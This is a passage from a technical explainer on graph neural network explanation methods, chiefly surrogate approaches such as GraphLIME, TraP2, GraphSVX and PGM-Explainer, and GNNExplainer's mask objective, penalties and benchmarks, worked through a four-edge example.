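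The TraP2 paper acknowledges this problem in one case. If the target has few direct neighbours, random deletions will often cut it off from the rest of the graph, so on two tree datasets TraP2 leaves the target's own edges unchanged. This keeps the altered graphs closer to the original, but TraP2 then never tests what happens when one of those edges is missing. In the four-edge example, it would have no edges left to delete.

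**The accuracy scores measure whether explanations find the right nodes, not how well they approximate the decision boundary.** Ji and colleagues used four synthetic datasets in which small motifs, such as five-node "houses", six-node cycles and 3-by-3 grids, are attached to a random graph or a tree. The GNN predicts a node's role, and the correct explanation is the nodes in its motif. Accuracy is the percentage of top-ranked nodes that belong to the motif.

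| Dataset | Random choice | GNNExplainer | TraP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-SHAPES | 1.9 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
| BA-COMMUNITY | 1.6 | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| TREE-CYCLE | 47.7 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| TREE-GRID | 74.6 | 76.3 | 86.5 |

TraP2 clearly leads only on TREE-GRID, where picking nodes at random already scores 74.6 because the computation graphs contain little besides the grid. Its lead on BA-SHAPES is 0.2 points. When Ji and colleagues reran the GNN on only the selected nodes, the prediction on TREE-GRID changed by 0.057 for TraP2 and by 0.069 for GNNExplainer.

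Both tests measure whether TraP2 picks useful nodes. A surrogate fitted to graphs very distant from the input can also pick useful nodes, because a node that matters in most random graphs often matters in the input too. Comparing the surrogate's predicted class with the GNN's on graphs a few edits away from the input would test the local boundary directly, but Ji and colleagues don't report this comparison.

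### Which altered graphs count as near?

Yuan and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to define the neighbourhood of a graph. In the four-edge example, the choice changes the explanation even though the GNN and the input stay the same:

| Altered graphs used to fit the class | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each edge kept with probability 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Each edge kept with probability 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
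| Only the original and its four single deletions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All subsets, with Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |

Edge *b* determines the class only when *a* and *c* are both missing. If each edge is kept with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^2$, so the coefficient of *b* falls from 0.25 to 0.01 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the surrogate is fitted only to single deletions, it reduces to the counterfactual explanation, which is the deletion of *a*. This is the most local explanation, but it does not show that *b* can substitute for *a* when *c* is absent.

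A neighbourhood can also be too small to contain any of the boundary. If the original graph had only the edges *a* and *b*, no single edit would change its class, and a surrogate fitted to the classes of graphs one edit away would have only zero coefficients. A user who wants to know which edge to delete needs a small neighbourhood, but one who wants to know what else could support the class needs a larger one, so a method that uses the same setting for every input, as TraP2 does, can't meet both needs.

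In their structural version of GraphLIME, Toyokuni and Yamada remove a small, fixed number of nodes or edges. Each edge becomes a feature that is 1 when the edge is present, and HSIC Lasso selects the edges whose presence is associated with the GNN's output. They tested this on graphs made of two cycles joined by a bridge, using a GNN that distinguished these from pairs of separate cycles without error on the test set. Each explanation used the original graph and 200 copies, each with three edges removed.

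Structural GraphLIME always ranked the bridge among the top two edges. GNNExplainer never did, and ranked it in the top five only 11% of the time. SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected subgraph, ranked it in the top two 39% of the time and always in the top five.

This test suits structural GraphLIME well. Deleting the bridge produces the kind of graph that the GNN learned to put in the other class, so deleting each edge in turn should also find the bridge. Toyokuni and Yamada also tuned the penalty on small graphs for which they knew the answer. SubgraphX did best on MUTAG, a real dataset of molecules, where Toyokuni and Yamada altered the node features instead of the structure because deleting atoms can produce graphs unlike those in the training data.

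*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) builds each sample outwards from the target. It includes each edge adjoining the target with a fixed probability, then does the same from the nodes it reaches. Every sample is therefore a connected subgraph that contains the target, and nearby nodes appear more often than distant ones. This avoids wasting samples on edges disconnected from the target, though the samples may still be much smaller than the original graph.

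GraphSVX, the method of Duval and Malliaros, replaces closeness with weights from game theory. It treats the target's neighbours and features as players who share credit for the prediction. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the player joins a group of others, taken over all orders in which the players could join. A linear regression recovers these values if a sample with $|z|$ of $M$ players present has the weight

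$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{M\,|z|}\binom{M-1}{|z|}^{-1}$$

With four players, samples with one or three present have a weight of 0.25, and samples with two present have 0.125, so a nearly empty graph counts as much as a nearly complete one. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty sample, which forces the surrogate to match the GNN on both. This weighting makes the credits add up, as in the last row of the table, where they sum to 1. But the surrogate is no longer local, since half of its most heavily weighted samples have lost almost all their players.

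GraphSVX removes a neighbour by deleting all of that node's edges. If this leaves only a distant node, no path connects it to the target, so it appears to have no effect. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it average features, so that the path carries the distant node's messages but adds little of its own.

More recent work suggests that keeping the changes in one area of the graph can itself cause errors. *QGraphLIME* (Jena, Shivottam and Mishra, 2025) extends structural GraphLIME to quantum graph neural networks, whose output varies from run to run because it comes from a quantum measurement. Jena and colleagues compared removing random nodes with removing nodes along a random walk, which keeps the changes close together. On graphs whose class depended on two separate hubs, they kept only the top-ranked nodes and measured how well the output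 agreed with the original. The score was about 0.87 with random removal and 0.46 with random walks. They conclude that the walks favour focused explanations but tend to leave out some important nodes.

### When edges matter only together

A linear surrogate fails when edges matter only in combination. Suppose a GNN predicts the positive class exactly when all six edges of a cycle are present. If each edge is kept with probability 0.5, the complete cycle appears in 1 in 64 altered graphs. Each edge's coefficient is the probability that the other five are present, which is 1/32. For the complete cycle, the surrogate predicts 0.11 instead of 1, so it puts the graph it is meant to explain in the wrong class. It also accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the GNN's output.

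A smaller neighbourhood helps here. If each edge stays with probability 0.9, each coefficient rises to 0.59. The surrogate then predicts 0.89 for the complete cycle and 0.30 when one edge is missing, so it classifies both correctly. But the six edges still have equal coefficients, so a user can't tell from them whether all six edges are necessary or each one contributes a little.

One remedy is a surrogate that can represent combinations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains that LIME surrogates generally have to be simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the local boundary. For graphs, *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It can express that one node matters only when another is in a certain state.

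PGM-Explainer changes node features rather than edges. It picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and records whether each prediction changes significantly. It then discards the nodes that show no statistical dependence with the target and searches for the Bayesian network that best fits the rest, with a penalty for complexity. An arrow in this network means that two nodes are dependent under these changes, whether or not an edge joins them in the original graph.

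Vu and Thai designed one of their six synthetic datasets so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role. PGM-Explainer found 95% of the correct nodes there, compared with 74% for SHAP, which assigns additive scores, and 61% for GNNExplainer. The gaps on the other datasets were mostly smaller, and they depend on which GNNExplainer results one uses. On the first of the six, the original GNNExplainer paper reported 0.925, but Vu and Thai got 0.729 with its published code.

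PGM-Explainer's advantage on the special dataset supports Vu and Thai's case against additive scores, but the method shares a weakness with GraphLIME. It tests each node against the target separately before it looks for combinations, so it can discard two nodes that affect the target only jointly. Vu and Thai prove that this screening keeps all the relevant nodes, but their proof excludes such cases by assuming that a Bayesian network can represent every dependence and independence in the data exactly.

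RelEx uses another GNN as the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues train a graph convolutional network to imitate the original model on the sampled subgraphs, then learn an edge mask on the imitation. The surrogate can represent a cycle, but it is no easier to interpret than the original, so the explanation has to come from the mask. Yuan and colleagues object that this adds a second approximation and that one could mask the original GNN directly. The objection is fair when the user has access to the model's gradients, but RelEx is for cases where the user can see only the model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to a rule-based model, which GNNExplainer cannot handle because the model provides no gradients.

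But the evidence for RelEx on GNNs is weak. On a dataset of trees with attached grids, its better version scored 0.587 at telling the correct edges from the others, compared with 0.567 for GNNExplainer and 0.5 for random scores. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, have since revived the idea of explaining a trained surrogate, for a different reason. A mask gives edges fractional weights that were absent from the original GNN's training data, so their method alternates between finding an explanation and retraining the surrogate on the resulting weighted graphs.

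Another remedy is to treat several edges as one unit. One version of Structural GraphLIME selects whole groups of nodes or edges, such as the chemical groups in a molecule, and another pushes linked nodes towards equal scores. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nitro group, whose effect on the prediction can exceed the sum of the effects of its bonds. The paper's method, SeeExplainer, splits the graph into clusters around nodes with many links. It then deletes each cluster and each edge between clusters in turn, and keeps those whose deletion lowers the output by more than deleting a single edge does on average. It does not fit a surrogate.

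SeeExplainer's threshold does not detect joint effects. A cluster of six edges whose effects add up would typically lower the output six times as much as an average edge and easily pass the threshold. A test for joint effects would compare the effect of deleting the whole cluster with the sum of the effects of deleting each edge alone. SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity on all ten datasets in the paper's tests, but its fidelity was practically identical at every sparsity level, which suggests that the size of its explanations did not change with the setting. The other methods may therefore have been limited to smaller explanations.

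### How many altered graphs are enough?

Structural GraphLIME uses about 200 altered graphs, PGM-Explainer between 400 and 4,000, and TraP2 1,500. A few hundred are plenty for edges that act on their own. In the four-edge example, the sampling error of a coefficient fitted to the class is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. With 201 samples, the error is 0.035, which is small enough to distinguish edge *b*'s coefficient of 0.25 from edge *d*'s coefficient of 0.

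Detecting a combination of edges takes more samples. For the six-edge cycle, 201 samples would contain the complete cycle about three times, and each coefficient of 0.03 would be less than twice its sampling error. With 1,500 samples, the complete cycle would appear about 23 times, and the coefficients would clearly exceed their sampling error. But if a GNN required all 12 edges of a 3-by-3 grid, 1,500 samples would more likely than not contain no complete grid. In that case every sample would have the same class, and a surrogate fitted to the class could not identify the edges that matter.

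Toyokuni and Yamada estimate that finding any important set among $n$ nodes could take $2^n$ samples. If the set has at most $K$ members, their estimate is $\binom{n}{K}2^K$, or 1,740 for pairs among 30 nodes and about 38 million for sets of six. These figures are pessimistic, because each altered graph provides one combination for every possible set at once. If each node is independently on or off with equal probability, each of the four on/off combinations of any pair appears about 50 times in only 201 samples.

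However, samples that stay close to the original graph are less likely to remove any given pair of edges together. If a method removes three of 20 edges at a time, about 30 of 200 samples will remove a given edge, but only about three will remove a given pair. A small neighbourhood therefore requires more samples to show whether one edge can substitute for another.

GraphSVX uses a limited number of samples and chooses those with the highest weights, which have almost all or almost none of the players present. This estimates individual contributions efficiently, but leaves few samples in the middle range, where combinations of several missing nodes would appear.

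Because the samples are random, a second run can also return a different explanation. Jena and colleagues address this by fitting many surrogates and reporting how often each node appears among the most important. To estimate the distribution of a single quantity across surrogates to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they show that it is enough to fit

$$m \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

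independent surrogates. An error of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185. This guarantees a good estimate of how much the surrogates vary, but says nothing about whether they resemble the model. If all of them are linear and the GNN responds only to a complete cycle, they can agree closely and still be wrong.

Jena and colleagues also compared their HSIC surrogates with logistic regression, which is linear. On graphs with one important hub, the HSIC surrogates ranked it first every time, and logistic regression did so 90% of the time. They conclude that nonlinear surrogates are better suited to these models, but when they kept only the top-ranked nodes, logistic regression matched the model's output slightly better, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.84 and 0.87 for the HSIC surrogates. The graphs had at most 16 nodes because simulating a quantum computer takes too much computation beyond that size,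 so it is unclear how well either kind of surrogate would do on larger graphs.

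## How does GNNExplainer learn a mask over edges?

GNNExplainer gives every edge in the computation graph a weight between 0 and 1, runs the GNN on the weighted graph and uses the gradient of the output to adjust the weights. It repeats this for at most a few hundred steps, and the edges with the highest weights then form the explanation. Surrogate methods instead sample hundreds of altered graphs and fit a simple model to the GNN's outputs on them.

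Ying and colleagues describe GNNExplainer's output as a compact subgraph and a few node features that most influence the prediction. They contrast this with methods that fit a local surrogate, and they don't claim to map the decision boundary. They derive a practical loss function from a quantity in information theory through several approximations, each of which affects what the final mask means.

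### The mutual-information objective

GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that maximises

$$MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted class and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the GNN gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

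The first term is the same for every candidate subgraph because the trained GNN's parameters are fixed. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021), in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, make this clearer by writing the term as the entropy of the prediction on the full computation graph. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the uncertainty of the GNN's prediction from the subgraph alone.

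The term "mutual information" is a little loose here. Mutual information averages over all possible subgraphs and can't be negative, but this objective uses one subgraph at a time and can be. In the four-edge example, where the logit is $z = -0.5 + 2a + b - c + 0d$, the full graph gives the positive class a probability of 0.82, with an entropy of 0.48. Keeping only edge *b* gives a probability of 0.62 and an entropy of 0.66, so the objective is 0.48 − 0.66, or about −0.19 before rounding. The full-graph entropy is the same whichever subgraph is chosen, so in practice the objective favours subgraphs on which the GNN is confident. One reviewer of the paper by Ying and colleagues asked what the strong motivation for using mutual information was.

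### From whole subgraphs to fractional edges

The full graph would often do well on this objective, so Ying and colleagues limit the size of $G_S$ to a constant $K_M$. They describe $K_M$ first as a number of nodes and in the next sentence as a number of edges. A reviewer asked whether this was a typo, and the published text still has both descriptions.

The search is also too large to carry out directly, because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate subgraphs (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*).

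GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a fractional weight instead of either keeping or deleting it. The adjacency matrix $A_c$ of the computation graph has a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere. The relaxed subgraph has a matrix $A_S$ whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and never exceed the matching entries in $A_c$. As a result, the method can weaken an edge but never add one, so it could not find the missing drug interaction in the earlier example from Villia and colleagues.

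Ying and colleagues interpret the fractions as probabilities. Instead of one subgraph, they consider a random subgraph drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{G}$, and minimise the expected entropy:

$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\, H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

A general distribution over subgraphs would need a probability for each of the $2^M$ candidates. Ying and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, which treats every edge as an independent coin toss. With $m_e$ for the probability that edge $e$ is present, the probability of a subgraph is

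$$P(G_S) = \prod_{e \in G_S} m_e \prod_{e \notin G_S} (1 - m_e)$$

so the distribution needs only one number per edge.

A reviewer objected that some explanations depend on combinations of edges. Suppose a GNN needs a path between two nodes, and either of two separate two-edge paths will do. If the mask includes each of the four edges independently with probability 0.5, it selects exactly one complete path and no other edges in only 1 of 8 draws on average, and no complete path in 9 of 16. The mask can instead give the edges of one path a weight of 1 and those of the other a weight of 0, but then the explanation leaves out the second path.

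However, treating edges as independent does not, in principle, rule out finding the best single subgraph. The expected entropy is an average over subgraphs, so no distribution can have a lower expected entropy than the best subgraph alone. Independent edges can represent that subgraph exactly, with probabilities of 1 for its edges and 0 for all others.

### The Jensen step

Estimating the expected entropy would mean running the GNN on many random subgraphs for every adjustment of the mask. GNNExplainer runs it once, on the average graph, in which each edge's weight is its probability:

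$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; H(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X = X_S)$$

To justify this, Ying and colleagues assume that the entropy is a convex function of the graph and apply Jensen's inequality. They call the new objective an upper bound on the old one. But under that assumption, Jensen's inequality would make the new objective a lower bound, because a convex function's value at the average is at most the average of its values. Minimizing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the original quantity is small.

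The convexity assumption is false, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge for neural networks in general, and it fails even for the four-edge node. Keeping only *a* gives a logit of 1.5 and keeping only *c* gives −1.5, and both have an entropy of 0.48. In the average of these two graphs, *a* and *c* each have a weight of 0.5, so the logit is 0 and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. The entropy of the average graph is therefore higher than the average entropy of the two graphs, so the new objective is not always a lower bound either.

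Ying and colleagues defend the step empirically, reporting that minimising the new objective, with added penalties, often leads to a local minimum that corresponds to a high-quality explanation. A reviewer noted that they did not measure how well the approximation matches the original objective.

### The sigmoid mask

Gradient descent can push a number to any value, but the edge weights have to stay between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer therefore learns a matrix $M$ of unrestricted numbers and passes each one through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The GNN then runs on

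$$A_c \odot \sigma(M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, so even a fully trained mask is slightly soft.

In the formula, the mask appears to change the graph before the GNN processes it. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, instead scales each message after the network has normalised it. If a network averages four messages and one is given a weight of 0, the sum of the other three is still divided by four, whereas deleting the edge would mean dividing by three.

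### Why entropy is not enough

Low entropy means that the GNN is confident, but not that it is confident in the original class. Cross-entropy corrects this by measuring only the probability of the class to be explained, $\hat y$. The loss becomes

$$-\ln P_\Phi\big(Y = \hat y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M), X = X_c\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the GNN and $X_c$ the features in the computation graph. The table compares the two measures for the four-edge node.

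| Edges kept | Logit z | Probability of positive | Entropy | Cross-entropy for positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| a, b | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| a | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| c | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1.70 |

If the explanation may contain only one edge, *a* and *c* give the same entropy, although *a* gives the original class and *c* the opposite one. If the target's own features contributed −0.6 instead of −0.5, the prediction on the full graph would still be positive, but *c* would give the lowest entropy of the four edges. Minimizing entropy would then explain a positive prediction with the only edge that makes it less likely. With cross-entropy, *a* is clearly better than *c* in both cases.

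Ying and colleagues make this switch without comment in the conference version of their paper. In a later revision, they explain that users may care less about the model's confidence than about why it predicts a certain class, or how to make it predict a different one. To answer the second question, the user puts the desired class into the loss. In the four-edge example, choosing the negative class gives a mask that keeps *c* and drops *a* and *b*.

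Cross-entropy still rewards confidence, even when the output moves away from the original. Edges *a* and *b* together score better than the full graph because they raise the probability of the positive class from 0.82 to 0.92. PGExplainer (Luo et al.), which trains a second network to predict the masks, uses a slightly different cross-entropy that weights the log-probability of each class by that class's original probability. Its loss is lowest when the masked graph reproduces the original 0.82, which edge *a* alone does exactly.

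### Penalties for size and indecision

The loss so far has no reason to drop an edge that does no harm. It also has no reason to prefer weights near 0 or 1. GNNExplainer therefore adds two penalties. In the form that He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, describe as the most popular, the full objective is

$$\min_M \; -\ln P_\Phi(\hat y \mid \text{masked graph}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_e m_e \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_e h(m_e)$$

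with $m_e = \sigma(M_e)$ and $h(m) = -m\ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$. The size penalty $\alpha$ charges a fixed price for each unit of mask and takes the place of the hard limit $K_M$ during training. The function $h$ is the entropy of a single edge's coin toss. It is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so the entropy penalty $\beta$ discourages fractional weights. This is a different entropy from the one in the original objective, which concerned the predicted class.

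Ying and colleagues set the size weight to 0.005 in all their experiments. They also mention a penalty, with a weight of 0.5, based on the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes which nodes are linked. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* includes only the two penalties in the formula, with default weights of 0.005 for size and 1 for entropy. Its documentation advises adjusting the size weight to suit the average number of edges per node. A reviewer of the original paper asked how much of the performance came from these penalties, but Ying and colleagues report results for only one set of weights.

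### Solving the four-edge example

For the four-edge node, let $p$ be the probability of the positive class on the masked graph. Without the entropy penalty, the derivative of the objective with respect to each edge's weight is

$$a:\; -2(1-p)+\alpha \qquad b:\; -(1-p)+\alpha \qquad c:\; (1-p)+\alpha \qquad d:\; \alpha$$

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction opposite to its derivative. Without a size penalty ($\alpha = 0$), the weights of *a* and *b* rise to 1 and the weight of *c* falls to 0, which gives $z = 2.5$. The weight of *d* stays where it started, because its derivative is 0. PyTorch Geometric leaves out any edge, such as *d*, whose gradient is exactly zero at the first step.

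He et al. prove the general version of this result. For a GNN with one linear layer, the best subgraph consists of exactly the edges that push the logit towards the predicted class. This closely links GNNExplainer to much simpler gradient methods.

Now let $\alpha$ be 0.1. The table shows gradient descent with a step size of 1 and all weights starting at 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, each step updates the weights directly and clips them to $[0, 1]$ instead of using the sigmoid. With the sigmoid, each derivative would also contain a factor $m_e(1-m_e)$, which slows the updates near 0 and 1 but leads to the same solution.

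| Step | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Logit z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 |

In the first step, $1-p$ is 0.378. The derivative for *a* is −0.655, so its weight would rise to 1.155 but is capped at 1. The weight of *b* rises by 0.278, while those of *c* and *d* fall by 0.478 and 0.1. After that, $p$ is already high, so raising the weight of *b* further would increase it only slightly. The derivative for *b* is zero when $1-p = 0.1$, so $p = 0.9$ and $z = \ln 9 = 2.20$. Since *a* and the target's own features contribute 1.5 to $z$, the weight of *b* settles at 0.70.

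The weight of 0.70 on edge *b* comes from the Jensen step, which runs the GNN on the average graph instead of averaging the loss over random subgraphs. If GNNExplainer averaged the loss, the result would be a mixture of 0.279 with *b* and 0.301 without it, including the size penalty, so the best choice would be to keep *b* for certain. On the average graph, *b* can have a fractional weight, which no real graph allows, and a weight of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.275, lower than with *b* fully present or absent.

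The size weight also determines whether *b* belongs to the explanation. The mask value of *b* stays at 1 when the weight is below 0.076, falls to 0 when it is above 0.182, and is fractional in between. The common default of 0.005 would keep both *a* and *b*. These limits depend on how confident the GNN is, so a weight that suits one prediction can be too large or too small for another.

An entropy penalty removes the fractional weight. With $\beta = 1$ and four edges, it adds $-0.25\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$ to each derivative. This term is 0 at a weight of 0.5 and pushes larger weights up and smaller weights down. As He and colleagues explain, the penalty has no average effect at the start, then speeds up whatever movement the first step began. In the example, *b* moves up first and ends at 1.

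But the penalty also creates a second local minimum. With *a* at 1 and the other two edges at 0, *b* ends at 0 if its weight starts below about 0.48, even though keeping *b* gives a lower loss. GNNExplainer starts from random values, so two runs can produce different explanations, as Di Mauro and colleagues often found in their experiments. The penalty has less effect in larger graphs because it averages over edges, while the size penalty sums over them. In a computation graph with 100 edges, its push on any one edge is 25 times weaker than in this four-edge example.

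### When does the training stop?

The example assumes that gradient descent runs until the weights settle, but the default settings in PyTorch Geometric often stop it much earlier. They use 100 steps of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, with a learning rate of 0.01. If an entry of $M$ starts at 0 and its gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves it by roughly 0.01 at each step, so it ends near 1 or −1, which gives a mask value of about 0.73 or 0.27.

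The rescaling also removes most of the information about how much each edge matters. In the example, edge *a* has twice the effect of *b*, but Adam would raise both mask parameters by nearly the same amount. After 100 steps, their order would depend mainly on their random starting values. In one experiment, He et al. raised the learning rate to 0.5 to make sure GNNExplainer converged.

The settings in the original paper would change the mask even less. Ying and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001 and 100 to 300 steps, which could move a mask value from 0.5 to only about 0.57, so their code may use different settings from the printed ones.

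### From a mask to a subgraph

The mask gives every edge a weight, and GNNExplainer removes the edges with low weights to get a subgraph. Ying and colleagues choose the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size $K_M$, including any ties. They then keep only the connected component that contains the node being explained or, when explaining a whole graph, the largest connected component.

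In the four-edge example, where *a* has weight 1 and *b* has weight 0.70, a threshold of 0.5 keeps both edges and a threshold of 0.8 keeps only *a*. Both subgraphs are still classified as positive, but their logits are 2.5 and 1.5, while the weighted graph that training produced has a logit of 2.20.

The procedure does not run the GNN again on the subgraph it returns, so that subgraph may not be sufficient to reproduce the original prediction. Suppose a node has ten edges that each contribute 0.3 to the logit, and its own features contribute −1. The full graph has a logit of 2. With $K_M$ set to 3, and small random differences to break the ties, the explanation would have a logit of −0.1 and belong to the other class. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes GNNExplainer's objective as capturing the sufficiency of an explanation.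 The loss does encourage sufficiency, but only a check on the final subgraph could confirm that the explanation is sufficient.

One of the original reviewers called the threshold arbitrary and asked how it affected the comparison with other methods. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of explanation methods for drug discovery, repeats the complaint. It adds that GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every prediction, which takes too much computation on very large biomedical graphs.

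### Features, links and whole graphs

GNNExplainer can learn a second mask, $F$, for node features. The same mask applies to all nodes in the explanation, so the result is a short list of features, as in GraphLIME. Multiplying a feature by 0 doesn't mask it if its value is already 0. For example, a GNN may classify a paper as not being about neuroscience because it lacks the word "neuron". The feature for that word is 0, so multiplying it by 0 changes nothing and the word would look irrelevant.

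To avoid this, Ying and colleagues replace masked features with random values from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

$Z$ contains values drawn from the features of the nodes in the explanation. A node keeps its own value where $F$ is 1 and gets the random value from $Z$ where $F$ is 0. In some draws the word "neuron" then appears, and the prediction changes if the word matters. The formula also lets the gradient reach $F$ despite the random draw. PyTorch Geometric instead multiplies the features by their mask, so the mask gets no gradient for a feature that is 0 at every node.

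When a GNN predicts whether two nodes have a link, GNNExplainer learns a mask for each of the two nodes. When the GNN classifies a whole graph, the mask covers all the edges, and the explanation may consist of several separate pieces because every node contributes to the prediction. When the GNN classifies a single node, the explanation tends to be connected, since an edge without a path to that node can't affect the prediction.

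Ying and colleagues also sketch a way to explain a whole class. They choose a typical node, match the explanations of other nodes in the class to that node's explanation, and take the median of the matched edges as a prototype. They tried this with ten explanations at a time and say that matching is difficult when the neighbourhoods vary.

### The original experiments

In 2019, Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic datasets with planted motifs, which Ji and colleagues later reused for TraP2. BA-SHAPES has 80 house-shaped motifs attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, plus some random edges. The GNN predicts whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. BA-COMMUNITY joins two such graphs and adds node features, and the GNN must also predict which of the two graphs a node belongs to. TREE-CYCLES and TREE-GRID each have 80 motifs attached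 to a binary tree.

The experiments compare GNNExplainer with two simple baselines. One ranks edges by the gradient of the GNN's loss. The other trains a separate graph attention network and ranks edges by their average attention weight, so it explains that network instead of the GNN that the other two methods explain. Each method's score measures how well its ranking separates the motif's edges from the others.

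| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-SHAPES | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| BA-COMMUNITY | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 |
| TREE-CYCLES | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 |
| TREE-GRID | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 |

GNNExplainer had the highest score on all four datasets. Ying and colleagues report relative gains of 17.1% on average and up to 43.0% on TREE-GRID. The 43.0% is the increase from the attention baseline's 0.612 to GNNExplainer's 0.875, and the 17.1% matches the average gain over both baselines. The average gain over gradients, the stronger baseline, is 13.1%. Most of that comes from TREE-GRID, and the gain is about 5% on BA-SHAPES and TREE-CYCLES.

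These scores depend on the assumption that the GNN uses the planted motif and nothing else. The GNNs were at least 95% accurate on the node tasks, so they probably used the motifs in some way, but a network might recognise a house from only some of its edges. Ying and colleagues also set $K_M$ to the true size of the motif, which a user with real data would not know.

For real data, the GNNExplainer paper shows example explanations but does not score them. MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of bacteria. GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which are known to be mutagenic. REDDIT-BINARY contains 2,000 online discussions, with users as nodes and replies as edges. In question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer picked out two or three users who replied to many others, which fits a pattern of a few experts answering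 most questions. In general discussions, it found tree-like patterns of reactions to a single topic. The gradient and attention baselines missed some of these structures, such as the rings in the molecules.

One reviewer asked for quantitative results on the real datasets too, and another asked for explanations of predictions that the GNN got wrong. The published paper mentions finding a model's mistakes as a use for GNNExplainer but doesn't test this. Later comparisons have been less favourable. In the node classification tests of *Measuring What Matters* (2026), GNNExplainer's edge scores reached 0.54 for pertinence, while integrated gradients, a refinement of the gradient baseline, reached 0.87.

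## What does a learned mask reveal about the boundary?

GNNExplainer trains its mask to keep the original class, which moves the masked graph away from the decision boundary. The GNN is least confident at the boundary between two classes, and the loss is lowest where the GNN is most confident in the original class. The finished mask therefore describes a graph well inside the class region and is of little use for judging how close the original graph is to the boundary.

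### Why training moves away from the boundary

With two classes, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the original class. The loss falls whenever the logit $z$ rises, so gradient descent keeps raising $z$ until no change to the edge weights can raise it further. Nothing in the loss makes gradient descent stop near the boundary at $z = 0$.

In the four-edge example, where $z = -0.5 + 2a + b - c + 0d$, training raises the logit from 1.5 to 2.5 by dropping *c*, which counts against the class. GNNExplainer's loss thus strengthens the prediction as well as preserving it, although *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (Sun, Valente and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier GNN explainers as aiming only to preserve it.

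Only the size penalty acts in the opposite direction. At the common setting of $\alpha = 0.005$, it starts to weaken an edge like *b*, which adds 1 to the logit, only when the logit exceeds 5.3. The four-edge node's logit never gets that high, so the penalty removes *d* without weakening *a* or *b*.

A much stronger penalty could move the mask back to the boundary, but only at one exact value. For the four-edge node, that value is $\alpha = 1$, 200 times the commonly used value, which gives *a* a weight of 0.25 and every other edge a weight of 0. With a slightly larger penalty, the masked graph is classified as negative and no longer explains the original prediction.

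### One mask, several boundaries

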